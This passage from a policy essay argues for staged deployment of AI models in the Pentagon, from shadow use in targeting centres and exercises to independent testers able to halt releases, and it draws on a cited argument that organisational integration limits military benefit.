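The Pentagon could introduce a model at different times for different uses. It could give a new model to office workers within 30 days while running it in the background in intelligence and targeting centres, where staff would compare its answers with their own but not act on them. A few units could then use it in exercises that included jamming and deliberately outdated records. The Pentagon would expand its use if the model met standards set in advance, and would keep the old system ready as a backup.

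This also helps with the uncertainty about when a war might start. If a crisis over Taiwan broke out in the second month, commanders could switch on a model that was already connected and whose main faults they knew. They would get most of the benefit of early fielding, and China would have had little chance to study the model in use.

Staged release has its own drawbacks. It needs evaluators, whom the department has been losing, and people may not take a system seriously while nothing depends on it. Under pressure to show monthly progress, officials could also treat each stage as a formality. Independent testers would make that less likely, provided they had the authority to stop a release.

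Staged release would do little for a military that could not integrate the models once they had passed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They write about society in general, but the war on Iran fits their argument. Central Command could produce a target list in minutes, yet an analyst's note from 2019 had not reached the people who needed it. A newer model would not have helped unless someone had connected the two databases.
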